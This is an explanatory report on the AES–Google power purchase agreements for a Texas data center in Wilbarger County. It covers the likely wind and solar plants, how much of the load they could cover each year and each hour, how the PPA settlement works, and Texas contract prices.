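# The AES–Google power agreements for the Wilbarger County, Texas, data center

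## What AES and Google announced in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Google and the AES Corporation announced that Google will buy electricity for a new data center in Wilbarger County, Texas, from power plants that AES will own and run nearby. Wilbarger is a rural county on the Oklahoma border whose largest town is Vernon. AES is an American company that owns power plants and local electricity utilities, and it has since become a takeover target.

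The main contracts are 20-year power purchase agreements (PPAs), under which a buyer purchases a power plant's output on agreed price terms. The companies also signed a separate energy management agreement, under which AES will arrange the data center's retail electricity supply and try to limit its cost. AES (2026) described this second contract only as "long-term", so the 20-year figure applies only to the PPAs. *AES signs 20-year power supply deal with Google*, a Reuters report from the same day (Kalia, 2026), describes a single 20-year agreement to supply the data center. AES referred to PPAs in the plural, which would be consistent with more than one plant, though AES did not say so.

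The companies issued separate press releases. In AES's, which was aimed at investors, chief executive Andrés Gluski presented the deal as proof that AES can deliver "powered land", meaning a site with its grid connection already secured. He added that AES had signed agreements for nearly 12 gigawatts with data center customers, including 9 gigawatts in PPAs directly with hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centers. AES's shares rose 1.2% before the market opened, according to Kalia. Google (2026) addressed Texans and gave much of its text to water, household bills and local development. It quoted Greg Tyra, the county judge (the head of county government in Texas), who said the county had worked with both companies "for the last couple of years", so the project was well along before the companies made it public.

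### Who does what

Put together, the two releases give this division of work:

| Task | Company | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the land | AES | Done |
| Interconnection agreements (the contracts that allow a plant or large customer to connect to the grid) | AES | Done |
| Building the shared electrical infrastructure | AES | To come |
| Developing, owning and operating the power plants | AES | To come; no dates given |
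| Retail supply, cost optimization and related services | AES | Agreed, for an unstated "long-term" period |
| Buying the power | Google | Agreed, for 20 years |
| Building and running the data center | Google | Under way, by Google's account |

AES is responsible for most of the electrical work, and the slowest preliminary steps were complete when the companies made their announcement. Kleber Costa, the chief commercial officer of AES's US renewables business, said AES was bringing Google "a site that is fully ready for construction". Google called this order "power first", in which the developer arranges land, grid connection and generation before the data center is built. As owner of the plants, AES also has to raise the money to build them.

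Google is AES's customer in Wilbarger County, but it owns the company supplying its sites in Haskell County and in Gray and Roberts Counties. That company, Intersect, develops power plants alongside data centers, and Google completed its purchase of it in March 2026.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the Texas grid

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity is produced or used. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy from one megawatt sustained for one hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Company statements sometimes confuse power and energy. Gluski spoke of "nearly 12 GW of energy", but gigawatts measure power, so the number is presumably the generating and other capacity under contract.

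The distinction matters for projects such as Intersect's Quantum in Haskell County. Informed Infrastructure's *Google and Intersect Deepen Texas Roots with New Data Center* (2026), a reprinted Google and Intersect press release, says Quantum combines 640 MW of solar panels with 1.3 gigawatt-hours of battery storage. The megawatt figure is the panels' maximum rate of production, and the gigawatt-hour figure is how much energy the batteries can hold, which is about what the panels would produce in two hours at full output. Neither figure alone is enough to determine whether a data center could run through the night.

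Wind and solar plants rarely run at full output. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year divided by what it would produce at full power all year. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. A 100 MW wind farm with a capacity factor of 40% produces 350,400 MWh in the same year, so matching the data center's annual use would take 250 MW of wind. (These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any plant in the deal.) Even then, supply and use would match only over the year as a whole. On a still evening, the wind farm might produce almost nothing while the data center kept drawing 100 MW.

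In most of Texas, the difference comes from the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which also operates the state's wholesale electricity market. The Texas Tribune reported that ERCOT has projected demand on its grid could nearly double by 2030, with data centers among the main causes. A new data center puts less strain on the grid if new power plants are built with it. How much less depends on the size and type of the plants, and the companies gave no figures on this.

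### What the companies left out

Neither release gives the price of the electricity, the capacity of the plants in megawatts, or the amount of power the data center will draw. The releases also don't name the plants, but the candidates are two AES projects called Four Horizons and Crescent. The companies did not specify the technologies beyond Google's word "clean". They gave no date for the first delivery of power, so the 20-year term has no public end date. Google did not say what the data center will cost.

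Without the price, outsiders cannot tell which company got the better bargain. They would also need the two capacities to check Google's statement that new clean plants will start up together with the data center "to meet its load". That phrase has at least two possible meanings. The plants might produce as much in a year as the data center uses, or, on a stronger reading, cover its use at every hour. Wind and solar plants could cover every hour only with a great deal of storage or some other backup.

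Google said in its release that it had contracted for more than 7,800 MW of new generation and capacity in Texas through PPAs. In November 2025, Google (2025) had put the total at more than 6,200 MW, so it grew by roughly 1,600 MW in a little over three months. The capacity of the AES plants cannot be worked out from this increase. Google named ten developers behind the 7,800 MW, among them Clearway, TotalEnergies and Ørsted, but did not break the total down by developer or say whether it included the Wilbarger contracts.

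The releases also describe the plants differently. Google promised "new clean power plants", while AES's description of the contracts mentioned "co-located power generation" and "generation assets" without the word "clean". The omission is weak evidence that the contracts leave room for a gas plant, because Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, spoke of "new clean generation" in AES's release, and AES's Costa called the project "clean" in Google's. When Google announced the Gray and Roberts site in June 2026, it stated that on-site gas would meet a minority share of demand. It made no such statement about Wilbarger, which is some reason, though not proof, to think that the plants under these PPAs burn no gas. This doesn't indicate where the data center's electricity comes from when those plants are idle.

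"Co-located" is a loose term that generally means a data center is built beside or close to the power plants that are to supply it, usually with shared electrical equipment. In its release, Google described this as "in close proximity to" the plants. *We're expanding our Texas presence with a new data center*, the short Google post that accompanied the release, used "built alongside" instead. A wind farm several miles away would fit the first phrase but only doubtfully the second. AES's mention of "shared electricity infrastructure" is more informative, since it implies that the plants and the data center will have at least some equipment in common. Neither company said which equipment, or whether any electricity will reach the data center without first passing through the public grid.

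### Why Google wants power quickly

Both companies stressed speed. AES said the arrangement would let Google "quickly expand its operations", and Google referred to "fast time to power".

The spending plans of Alphabet, Google's parent company, explain the hurry. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its forecast of capital spending for the year to $195–205 billion, from $180–190 billion a quarter earlier, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's account of the earnings call, *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). The finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company was still short of supply, as it had been for several quarters. Alphabet had also agreed to rent AI chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Its spending has kept climbing since, reaching $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated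 that Alphabet would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan.

Ashkenazi was describing a general shortage of computing capacity, which can come from a lack of chips or buildings as well as electricity. Still, a company paying that much to rent someone else's machines has good reason to prefer a site where the grid connection is already secured, even if the electricity costs somewhat more.

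In November 2025 Google announced that it would invest $40 billion in Texas through 2027. It then had two data center campuses in the state, both in Ellis County, south of Dallas. The Midlothian campus dates from 2019, and Google announced the Red Oak campus in 2023 (Community Impact, 2025). The $40 billion was for three more data centers, one in Armstrong County in the Panhandle and two in Haskell County near Abilene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Invest $40 Billion in New Data Centers in Texas* (2025). Google added Wilbarger County to its plans in February 2026, and Gray and Roberts Counties in June.

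It is unclear whether the $40 billion includes the Wilbarger data center, which was not among the three sites in the original announcement. Google now mentions the programme and the Wilbarger announcement in one sentence on its Texas page, but the sentence does not make clear whether the data center is part of the programme.

### The data center since February

Google's February post described the data center as "under construction". The June press release about the Gray and Roberts site, which Intersect also published, lists Wilbarger among the counties where Google has data centers under construction.

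Two state registrations from July 2026 give more detail about a site on FM 2897, a rural road near Vernon. Owners of large building projects in Texas have to register them with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR), which checks that they comply with the state's accessibility standards. *Project Rise 1A in Vernon, TX*, a page on Zabalist, a website that republishes such records, lists a 991,000-square-foot data center registered on 11 July, with an estimated construction cost of $500 million and a schedule running from 31 March 2026 to 31 March 2028. Zabalist's *Rise 2A in Vernon, TX* lists a second registration, from 15 July, with the same size, cost and schedule. The owner is Planton Investments LLC in one registration and "Platon Investments LLC" in the other, presumably a misspelling.

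Google's name is not in either record as Zabalist presents it. *Google вложит $1 млрд в 2 дата-центра в Техасе* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news item based on Data Center Dynamics, attributed both filings to Google. Stronger evidence comes from the *Google* page for the site on Baxtel, a company that tracks data centers, which reports that AES assembled 808 acres on FM 2897 south of the village of Oklaunion and sold the land to a Google affiliate in December 2025. The sale makes the attribution to Google hard to doubt, though the location alone would not settle it, since Baxtel also shows a facility of another data center company, Sabey, at Oklaunion.

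Google's own statement remains the best evidence that construction is under way, and the reported dates are less certain. Darth Sahara reported that construction of the first building began on 31 March 2026, but that is the scheduled start date in the filing, and Zabalist warns that such dates do not confirm that work has started. Zabalist's own pages describe the project as "under construction" in one place and in a "pre-construction phase" in another. Data Center Map's *Google Project Rise Campus* shows a change to "under construction" on 1 April 2026, the day after the scheduled start, so it may rest on the same filing and should not count as independent evidence.

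Google used the phrase "under construction" five weeks before the scheduled start of the registered building work. It may have been referring to clearing and levelling the site, which can happen well before that work begins. It may also have meant early work on the power plants, since Costa said AES and Google were advancing construction on a "combined data center and generation campus."

Google may well spend several times the $1 billion total in the filings for Wilbarger, because the scope of work lists the buildings, mechanical and electrical yards, fire lanes, a security entrance and utilities, but no computing equipment. By comparison, $40 billion for three data centers comes to about $13 billion each, and Baxtel reported in November 2026 that Google had put the cost of its first campus in Wyoming at $17 billion.

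Cleanview, another tracker, expects the data center to open in 2027 with a capacity of 850 MW. Neither company has stated that date or that capacity, and 2027 is earlier than the completion date in both filings. In late November 2026, Baxtel still listed the campus as under construction, with a planned opening in 2028 and possible expansions through 2034.

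## Which power plants are involved and how much of the demand they could meet

The two candidates for the unnamed plants are Four Horizons, a 945 MW wind farm that AES is building in Baylor County, and Crescent, a 545 MW solar plant that AES plans in Wilbarger County. If these are the plants, and if the data center can draw the 850 MW that Cleanview reports, they would produce a little over 60% of the electricity it would use in a year at full load. They would meet almost none of its demand on a still winter evening.

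### The evidence for Four Horizons and Crescent

Such secrecy is common in Texas. Goldenstein and Foxhall (2026) reported in *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* that developers use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to keep the details of their deals from the public, and that even state officials want more openness. Identifying the plants requires comparing the announcement with documents that AES produced for other purposes.

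AES's *2025 Annual report* to the federal securities regulator is the most reliable of those documents, because AES can face penalties for misleading investors in it. The report includes a table of the renewable plants that AES had under construction. Four Horizons is the largest wind farm in the table, at 945 MW, and AES gives its location only as Texas. AES owns 75% of the project and expects commercial operation to begin between the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. The table does not list customers, so the absence of Google's name is not evidence against a link. AES does name the customers of plants that are already running, including Google at several sites in Chile.

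AES's web page for the project, *Four Horizons*, lists it in Baylor County, which borders Wilbarger County to the south. The page doesn't mention Google or a data center.

AES's construction table lists only two other Texas plants, and neither fits well. Armadillo, a 200 MW solar plant, was due in the first half of 2026, long before the data center could use its output. Buffalo Gap, at 527 MW, is a repowering, which means fitting new equipment to an existing wind farm, whereas Google promised new plants. AES also had 46 GW of American projects in development, so the contracts could involve a plant that no outsider has linked to Google. But according to Google's *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth*, the typical American project built between 2018 and 2023 took more than four years to get from proposal to construction. A plant starting up with the data center in 2027 or 2028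 must therefore have been well advanced when the companies made their announcement.

AES wrote in its annual report that it usually signs long-term contracts for a new plant's output before construction starts. Four Horizons therefore probably had a buyer by the end of 2025. Google may have been that buyer, since the county had been working with both companies for about two years, but another customer may already have bought some or all of the output.

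AES's project page, *Crescent Solar*, places Crescent in Wilbarger County, where the data center is, which supports the case that it is one of the plants involved. But the page describes the project as "planned" and "under development" and doesn't mention Google, and AES left Crescent out of the construction table.

The connection between both projects and the data center comes from a filing that Cleanview described just after the announcement. Cleanview's newsletter *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* reported that AES had filed a document in December 2025 about connecting an 850 MW data center to a project with 945 MW of wind and 600 MW of solar. The newsletter did not reproduce the document or name the agency that received it. It put Google's name in parentheses after "data center", which suggests that the filing did not name Google and that Cleanview made the identification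 itself.

Four Horizons is very probably one of the plants. Its capacity matches the wind figure to the megawatt, the wind farm is in the next county, and Cleanview expected the wind phase to start up in August 2027, within the period that AES gave investors. Crescent is probably another, but its final size and start date are uncertain. The solar figure is 55 MW higher than the one on AES's page for Crescent. AES may have changed the design between the two documents or measured capacity in two different ways (solar developers quote both the output of the panels and the smaller amount that reaches the grid).

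None of this shows how much of the output Google has bought. The PPAs could cover only part of Four Horizons, with AES selling the rest elsewhere. The calculations below assume that Google buys all the output of both plants, so they give the most that these plants could contribute.

### Whether a wind farm in the next county is co-located

The data center site is near Oklaunion, in the northern half of Wilbarger County. Baylor County borders Wilbarger to the south, so the nearest turbines are probably more than ten miles from the data center.

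When Google announced its Haskell County data centers in November 2025, it defined "co-located" more strictly, as "built directly alongside" a solar and battery plant. The wording for Wilbarger County may be looser because some of the electricity comes from another county, or just because a different person wrote it.

Texas regulators use the word in a more electrical sense. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205* deals with large customers co-located with existing generators under a net metering arrangement, in which the customer's consumption and the generator's output count as one net flow at a shared connection to the grid. On that approach the wiring matters more than the distance. A wind farm 20 miles away could qualify if its line ended at the shared connection, and one across the road might not if it had a connection of its own. (The rule covers existing generators,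 so it may not govern a wind farm that is still under construction.)

AES could connect Four Horizons to the site in two main ways. It could run a private high-voltage line from the substation that collects the turbines' output north into Wilbarger County, to a second substation that also serves the solar plant and the data center. Electricity from the turbines could then reach the data center without crossing the public grid, and the site would use the grid only to export surplus power or make up a shortfall. Alternatively, AES could connect the wind farm to the nearest public transmission line in Baylor County. Google would still buy the output under its contract, but the electricity would go into the Texas grid rather than directly to the data center.

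The evidence favors a private line but does not prove there will be one. AES is to build shared electrical equipment, and Cleanview described the wind and solar plants as a single project to which the data center would connect. AES's list of permits for Four Horizons includes Nationwide Permit 57, a federal permit for electric lines that cross streams and wetlands. A private line to Wilbarger County might need this permit, but so might the cables between the turbines.

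A power plant that shares a grid connection with a data center may be too small to run it. At Goodnight, Google's campus in Armstrong County, 525 MW of approved grid load is netted financially against a 265.5 MW wind farm, according to *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026). At a capacity factor of 40%, that wind farm would produce 106 MW on average, a fifth of the load. The plants in Wilbarger and Baylor Counties would be much larger relative to their data center, with 1,545 MW of generating capacity for 850 MW of demand, according to Cleanview's figures.

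### How much power the data center will draw

The 850 MW figure appears in both the newsletter and Cleanview's tracker entry, *Google Wilbarger County Data Center*. Both come from the same firm and probably from the same filing, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The size of the buildings gives a rough check on the data center's demand. Trinetti put Goodnight at 4.2 million square feet for about 1 GW of critical IT capacity, meaning the power available to computing equipment. The two buildings that a Google affiliate has registered near Vernon total 1.98 million square feet, so at Goodnight's density they would hold about 470 MW of computing equipment. Assuming cooling and other overheads add a tenth, the total would be about 520 MW. The overhead may be higher because the data center will use air cooling, which usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling.

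On this estimate, 850 MW would be enough for a little over three buildings of the registered size, so it is more likely to be the limit for the whole campus than the demand in 2028. That would be consistent with Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center*, which lists expansions through 2034. The estimate is uncertain because Google could install more equipment in each building at Vernon than at Goodnight, but it is a reason to do the calculation for a smaller data center as well as for the full 850 MW.

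Data centers also rarely draw their maximum power around the clock. If the campus averaged 80% of its full load, its demand would average 680 MW.

### The balance over a year

Annual matching compares the total clean electricity a company buys in a year with the total it uses, whatever the time of day.

Running at its full load of 850 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year, the data center would use 7.45 million MWh. The plants' output depends on their capacity factors, which AES does not give on either project page. If the capacity factors were 40% for wind and 27% for solar, the Four Horizons wind farm would produce 3.31 million MWh a year and a 600 MW solar plant 1.42 million MWh. The total, 4.73 million MWh, is 64% of what the data center would use.

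It is easier to follow the same calculation in average megawatts. The wind farm would average 378 MW (40% of 945) and the solar plant 162 MW (27% of 600), so together they would average 540 MW. Any data center with an average demand of up to 540 MW could match its annual use with these plants. Here are the results for the different plant sizes and levels of demand:

| Plants | Average output | Share of 850 MW (full load) | Share of 680 MW (80% of full load) | Share of 520 MW (two buildings, estimated) |
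|---|---|---|---|---|
| 945 MW wind and 600 MW solar | 540 MW | 64% | 79% | 104% |
| 945 MW wind and 545 MW solar | 525 MW | 62% | 77% | 101% |
| 945 MW wind only | 378 MW | 44% | 56% | 73% |

The difference between the two solar figures changes the result by only two or three percentage points, less than a modest error in the wind assumption would. With capacity factors of 45% for wind and 30% for solar, the plants would cover 71% of full load, and with 35% and 24% they would cover 56%.

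The bottom row matters more because AES had not listed Crescent as under construction at the end of 2025. If the wind farm starts up first, as Cleanview's mention of a "wind phase" implies, the data center could have only wind power in its early years. Demand would also be lower then, since operators fill large data centers with equipment gradually. The plants could therefore meet more of the demand in 2028 than in the 2030s, when Google may have added buildings, unless AES or another developer also adds plants.

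The plants would need a combined capacity factor of 55% to cover the full 850 MW over a year. If the solar plant runs at 27%, the wind farm would have to reach 73%, which is far beyond what turbines on land achieve. No plausible error in the assumptions is large enough to explain the difference. Either the data center uses much less than 850 MW on average, or these two plants don't match its annual consumption.

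### The balance hour by hour

Hourly matching is stricter. It counts clean generation in each hour only up to that hour's consumption. The hourly share is the sum of those amounts over the year divided by the year's total consumption. A surplus in one hour does not count toward another unless a battery has stored it.

The hourly share cannot exceed the annual share, which is 64% when the data center runs at full load. It is lower if the plants sometimes produce more than the data center uses. If a tenth of their output were surplus, for example, the hourly share would be 57%.

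Four types of hour illustrate how the mix would perform with 600 MW of solar and a data center drawing its full 850 MW. The output levels are assumptions chosen to resemble such hours, not forecasts for these sites.

| Hour | Wind output | Solar output | Total | Share of 850 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy night | 756 MW (80% of capacity) | 0 | 756 MW | 89% |
| Sunny summer afternoon, light wind | 236 MW (25%) | 510 MW (85%) | 746 MW | 88% |
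| Sunny spring afternoon, strong wind | 567 MW (60%) | 510 MW (85%) | 1,077 MW | 127% |
| Still winter evening | 47 MW (5%) | 0 | 47 MW | 6% |

The best argument for combining wind and solar is that wind on the Texas plains tends to be stronger at night than on summer afternoons, so the solar plant produces most when the turbines are often slow. Each plant partly fills the long gaps the other would leave on its own. With 545 MW of solar, the two plants would meet 82% of demand in the summer afternoon example instead of 88%.

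On the windy spring afternoon, the plants would have 227 MW to spare. That surplus would go to the grid if the shared connection could carry it. It would raise the share of annual demand the plants meet, but it would not supply the data center at any other hour.

On a still winter evening, the data center would need about 803 MW from elsewhere, or 633 MW if it ran at 80% of full load. More solar panels would not help after sunset, and more turbines would add very little. A battery could help, but neither company has mentioned one for this site. To supply 803 MW through a 14-hour winter night, it would have to hold about 11,200 MWh. The batteries at Quantum, in Haskell County, would last about an hour and a half at that load. Google has since signed a deal for a much larger solar project in Arkansas, due in 2029, with 2,900 MWh of storage (Johnson, 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas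 solar and storage project*). That storage could supply 803 MW for less than four hours.

Such an evening would also tend to be a bad time to rely on the grid, because still weather can cover a large area. When Four Horizons stops, other Texas wind farms are likely to be producing little as well. ERCOT's *MORA November 2026* (2026), a monthly outlook on whether supply will be adequate, includes a chart of the risk of an energy emergency when wind is low, along with the availability of battery storage. ERCOT's summer edition, *MORA July 2026* (2026), has a similar chart, so the concern isn't limited to winter.

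ERCOT's longer-term forecasts also now credit wind and solar plants according to how much they help in the hours with the greatest risk of a shortage, a change that began with the *Capacity Demand and Reserves Report December 2024* (2025). This reduced the wind and solar capacity that ERCOT counts as available, although batteries, which it included in its reserve margin for the first time, partly offset the reduction. The same reasoning applies to a single data center, because an average of 540 MW over the year is a poor guide to what the plants will deliver in the few hundred hours when electricity is scarcest.

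### Whether the supply is "near round-the-clock"

Cleanview wrote that using both wind and solar "enables near round-the-clock clean energy" and that the data center would be "powered almost entirely by co-located renewables".

The statement about round-the-clock supply is true only in the sense that wind and solar together would provide some clean electricity in most hours of the day and night. Plants that average 540 MW can't cover an 850 MW load in more than 64% of hours, and reaching 64% would require them to produce exactly 850 MW in those hours and nothing in the rest, which is impossible. The data center would need some other supply for at least 3,200 hours a year. The real number would be considerably higher, because wind and solar output varies continuously and much of it would come in hours when the plants covered only part of the load.

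Cleanview's own capacity figures don't support "almost entirely" unless the data center runs far below 850 MW. If the campus had two buildings drawing about 520 MW, the plants would produce roughly as much electricity in a year as the data center used, and the claim would be fair on an annual basis. Even then, it would be too strong on an hourly basis, because the plants would supply 9% of that smaller load on the still winter evening. Cleanview acknowledged in the same newsletter that Google would depend on the grid when wind and solar output dropped, so it differs from these estimates on how often that would happen.

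Google promised clean generation "to meet its load" but did not commit to a percentage. If the plants are Four Horizons and Crescent, they could generate enough electricity over a year to match what the first buildings use, but not enough to match the full campus at full load. The plants are clean in the sense that wind turbines and solar panels burn no fuel, but when they fall short the data center will draw on the grid, which runs partly on gas and coal.

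In 2020, Google set a goal of running on carbon-free electricity every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. It reported a global average of 66% for 2024. Google also counts the carbon-free part of the grid electricity it uses, so the percentage it reports for Wilbarger County could be higher than the share the plants supply. For example, if the plants supplied 57% of the electricity hour by hour, and 40% of the grid power that filled the gaps was carbon-free, Google would report 74%.

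AES markets a type of product that would raise that figure. Its annual report describes "24/7 carbon-free energy offerings" for large data centers, which combine renewable plants, storage and careful choice of where to locate the demand. The Wilbarger County project has the location and very probably the renewable plants, but neither company has announced any storage.

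## How the 20-year purchase contracts and the energy management agreement work

Google's PPAs with AES set a price for electricity from the new plants. Under the energy management agreement, AES manages the data center's entire electricity supply, including during hours when the plants produce little. Neither the price nor the type of PPA is public. The clauses described here are typical of American wind and solar contracts, and those for Wilbarger County may differ.

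### What a PPA has to settle

A PPA has to fix more than a price and a number of years. The main terms are these:

| Term | What the parties have to agree | What is public about Wilbarger County |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who sells, who buys and who guarantees the payments | AES and Google, without the names of any subsidiaries |
| Quantity | All of the output, a share of it or a fixed amount every hour | Nothing |
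| Price | Dollars per MWh, flat or rising over the years | Nothing |
| Term | Start date and length | 20 years, with no start date |
| Delivery point | Where on the grid the buyer takes the power, or which location's market price applies | Only that the plants are "co-located" |
| Renewable energy certificates | Whether the buyer gets them | Nothing |
| Remedies | What the seller owes if the plant is late or underperforms | Nothing |

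In its 2025 annual report, AES wrote that long-term PPAs for its American renewable plants set the energy price on "the entire production" of those plants. Under this kind of contract, known in the industry as "as-generated", the buyer pays for each megawatt-hour whenever the wind or sun provides it. The Wilbarger contracts are probably of this type, but Google may have bought only part of the output. At several Chilean plants, AES lists Google alongside other, unnamed customers.

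A renewable energy certificate (REC) is a tradable record that a plant generated one megawatt-hour from a renewable source. Its holder can claim the clean electricity, so Google would almost certainly want the RECs from these plants. pv magazine's *Uncertainty looms as U.S. solar PPA prices climb for second straight quarter* (2026) reported that proposed changes to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies use to count their emissions, could subject such claims to hourly matching and a test of whether the power could physically reach the buyer. Plants next to the data center should pass the delivery test easily, but hourly matching would be much harder.

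Remedies usually include damages for each day of delay, a right to cancel after a long delay, and a guarantee that the equipment will be in working order for most of the year. That last guarantee covers broken turbines but not a lack of wind.

### Physical and financial contracts

In a physical PPA, the seller delivers electricity to the agreed point and the buyer pays the contract price for it. In a financial PPA, also known as a virtual PPA, no electricity passes between the two companies. The plant sells its output on the wholesale market, the customer buys its electricity in the ordinary way, and the companies settle the difference in cash:

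payment to the buyer = (market price − contract price) × output

The seller pays the buyer if the result is positive, and the buyer pays the seller if it is negative. The two types are close enough in value that S&P Global (2026), which began publishing daily Texas PPA prices in February, collects data on both and converts it all to a financial basis.

Under a utility tariff, by contrast, a regulator sets the price, and the utility supplies as much power as the customer uses at any hour. The regulator can later change the price, and the utility can often pass on changes in its fuel costs. A utility customer therefore has a more dependable supply than the buyer in an as-generated PPA, but lacks that buyer's certainty about price.

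In Wilbarger County, AES pays to build the plants, bears the risk of breakdowns and keeps whatever they are worth after 20 years. Google would have done all of this itself if it had chosen to own the plants, as it can elsewhere in Texas through Intersect.

The shared electrical equipment and AES's role in retail supply make a physical contract somewhat more likely, because AES could deliver the plants' output to Google as part of the data center's supply. But a financial PPA would also work with the same equipment.

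### The settlement in two example hours

Suppose Google has a financial PPA at $40/MWh for all the output of a wind farm, and its data center uses 700 MWh every hour. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Windy hour | Still hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm's output | 800 MWh | 100 MWh |
| Market price | $10/MWh | $150/MWh |
| Cost of 700 MWh on the market | $7,000 | $105,000 |
| Settlement | Google pays AES $24,000 | AES pays Google $11,000 |
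| Google's net cost | $31,000 | $94,000 |

In the windy hour, the settlement is ($10 − $40) × 800, or −$24,000, so Google pays AES $24,000 on top of its $7,000 electricity bill. In the still hour, the settlement is ($150 − $40) × 100, so AES pays Google $11,000 toward its $105,000 electricity bill.

A physical PPA would give the same totals. In the windy hour, Google would pay AES $32,000 for 800 MWh and resell the 100 MWh it didn't need for $1,000. In the still hour, it would pay AES $4,000 and buy the other 600 MWh for $90,000. (This assumes that the market price is the same at the wind farm and at the data center.)

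Over the two hours Google pays $125,000, compared with $112,000 if it had no PPA. The contract can still benefit Google, since a windy hour with a market price of $60 would have earned it $16,000. But because the settlement depends on the plant's output, this kind of contract protects the buyer least when output is low and prices are high, and in Texas those conditions tend to coincide.

A contract for a fixed 700 MWh would have solved this for Google, which would have paid $28,000 in each hour. But AES would have been 600 MWh short in the still hour and would have lost $66,000 by buying that power at $150 per MWh after selling it at $40. Any seller would want a much higher price for taking on that risk.

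Power can cost far more in a real shortage than in the example. The day-ahead price in Texas, which buyers and sellers settle the day before delivery, peaked at $4,213/MWh on 25 August 2023, according to Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*. If the wind farm had produced 100 MWh in that hour, Google would have received about $417,000 from AES and still paid about $2.5 million.

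Prices like that have become rare. Wamsted and Feaster counted 75 days in the summer of 2023 when day-ahead prices went above $125, but only five in the summer of 2026, when the highest was $229. They credit new solar plants and batteries for the drop, which came despite record demand. Low prices are common. Modo Energy's *ERCOT Solar and Wind July 2026* (2026) put the average price Texas wind farms received in May 2026 at $17.18/MWh. A buyer with a $40 contract would have paid out about $23 for every megawatt-hour that month. May is a mild month, so the full-year average is probably higher, but recent prices have been closer to the example's windy hour than to its still one.

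Wind may still be a better hedge than solar. *Where Did All the ERCOT Wind Interest Go?* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, found that the growth of solar has pushed peak prices later into the evening, when panels produce little and turbines can still run. On the day of record demand in July 2026, the real-time price peaked at $378 late in the evening, as batteries ran down. But the advantage isn't visible every month. In May, solar plants received an average of $17.15/MWh, three cents less than wind farms.

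### What wind and solar contracts cost in Texas

The most detailed public PPA prices come from Platts, the part of S&P Global that assesses commodity markets. Brunetti and Sequera (2026) reported them for March. LevelTen Energy, which runs a PPA marketplace, tracks developers' asking prices, and pv magazine published LevelTen's figures for the end of 2025. The data company Pexapark provides a third set in *PPA Fair Values Fall to One-Year Low* (2026).

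| Contract in ERCOT | Price per MWh | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solar, ten years or longer | $40.59–41.33 | March 2026 | Brunetti and Sequera |
| Wind, one to five years | $37.70–38.30 | March 2026 | Brunetti and Sequera |
| Solar, one to five years | Mid-$30s | February–March 2026 | Brunetti and Sequera |
| Solar, developers' offers (a quarter were cheaper) | $49 | Late 2025 | pv magazine |
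| Solar, five years, North Hub | $45.48–47.73 | April 2026 | Pexapark |

None of these is the price of a 20-year contract with a new wind farm, which is probably the largest part of what Google bought. Platts has a long-term price for solar but only a short-term one for wind, and it adjusts its prices to a 200 MW plant, about a fifth the size of Four Horizons.

New wind probably costs more than the short-term figure suggests. Texas wind prices rose 19% during 2025, an increase pv magazine attributed to the data center boom. Across North America, wind contract prices rose 13.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as fast as solar (Penrod, 2026, *Solar PPA prices jump 5% in Q3, mainly on new trade tariffs*). The main problem is short supply, which LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index, Q2 2026* (2026) blamed on the Defense Department. Since August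 2025, the department has issued almost none of the agreements that new wind projects need. Developers with a fully permitted wind farm can charge a premium. A LevelTen executive told ESG Dive's sister publication that the shortage is worse in Texas because most wind buyers are looking for projects there.

AES was building Four Horizons during this shortage. That would have given it a strong position in negotiations, unless it had agreed the price with Google earlier.

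A reasonable guess for the price of power from new plants under contracts signed around the start of 2026 is $40–50/MWh, though the actual price could easily fall outside that range. At that price, Google would pay AES $132 million to $166 million a year for the estimated output of Four Horizons, before accounting for the electricity's market value. Buyers who waited may pay more. Brunetti and Sequera cite a forecast in which new Texas solar contracts reach the $60s in 2028. Their article also gives $52 for West Texas that year if output is poor, which is hard to reconcile with a base case in the $60s, so the forecast deserves only modest weight.

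### Who bears each risk

A fixed price moves most of the price risk on the plants' output from AES to Google. AES no longer loses revenue when market prices fall, but it gives up the extra profit when they rise. Google wants that exposure because it offsets part of its own electricity bill, which rises and falls with the same market. A flat price would still leave AES exposed to inflation. If the price were $40 for 20 years and inflation averaged 2.5%, the final payments would be worth about $24 in today's money. AES ties most of its long-term contracts in Chile to consumer prices, so it may have asked for annual increases in Texas too.

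When the weather reduces output, such as in a year with little wind, AES has less electricity to sell and Google has less protection against high prices. AES will have allowed for this in its price, because the plants cost nearly the same to build and run however much they produce. In the forecasts that Brunetti and Sequera describe, pessimistic assumptions about output raise the price of a solar contract by 20–35%.

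Location risk comes from differences in market prices across the grid. Suppose congested power lines hold the price at the wind farm to $10, while the regional hub price, an average over a wide area, is $25. If the contract uses the hub price, AES sells its power for $10 and receives $15 from Google, for a total of $25 instead of $40. If the contract uses the wind farm's own price, Google pays AES $30, which brings the total to the full $40. These gaps have been widening, and developers are adjusting their prices to match, according to S&P Global's *North American PPA Market Report* (2026). A shared connection would remove much of the risk, because electricity that Google uses on the site doesn't cross congested lines. A wind farm with its own connection in Baylor County would still be exposed.

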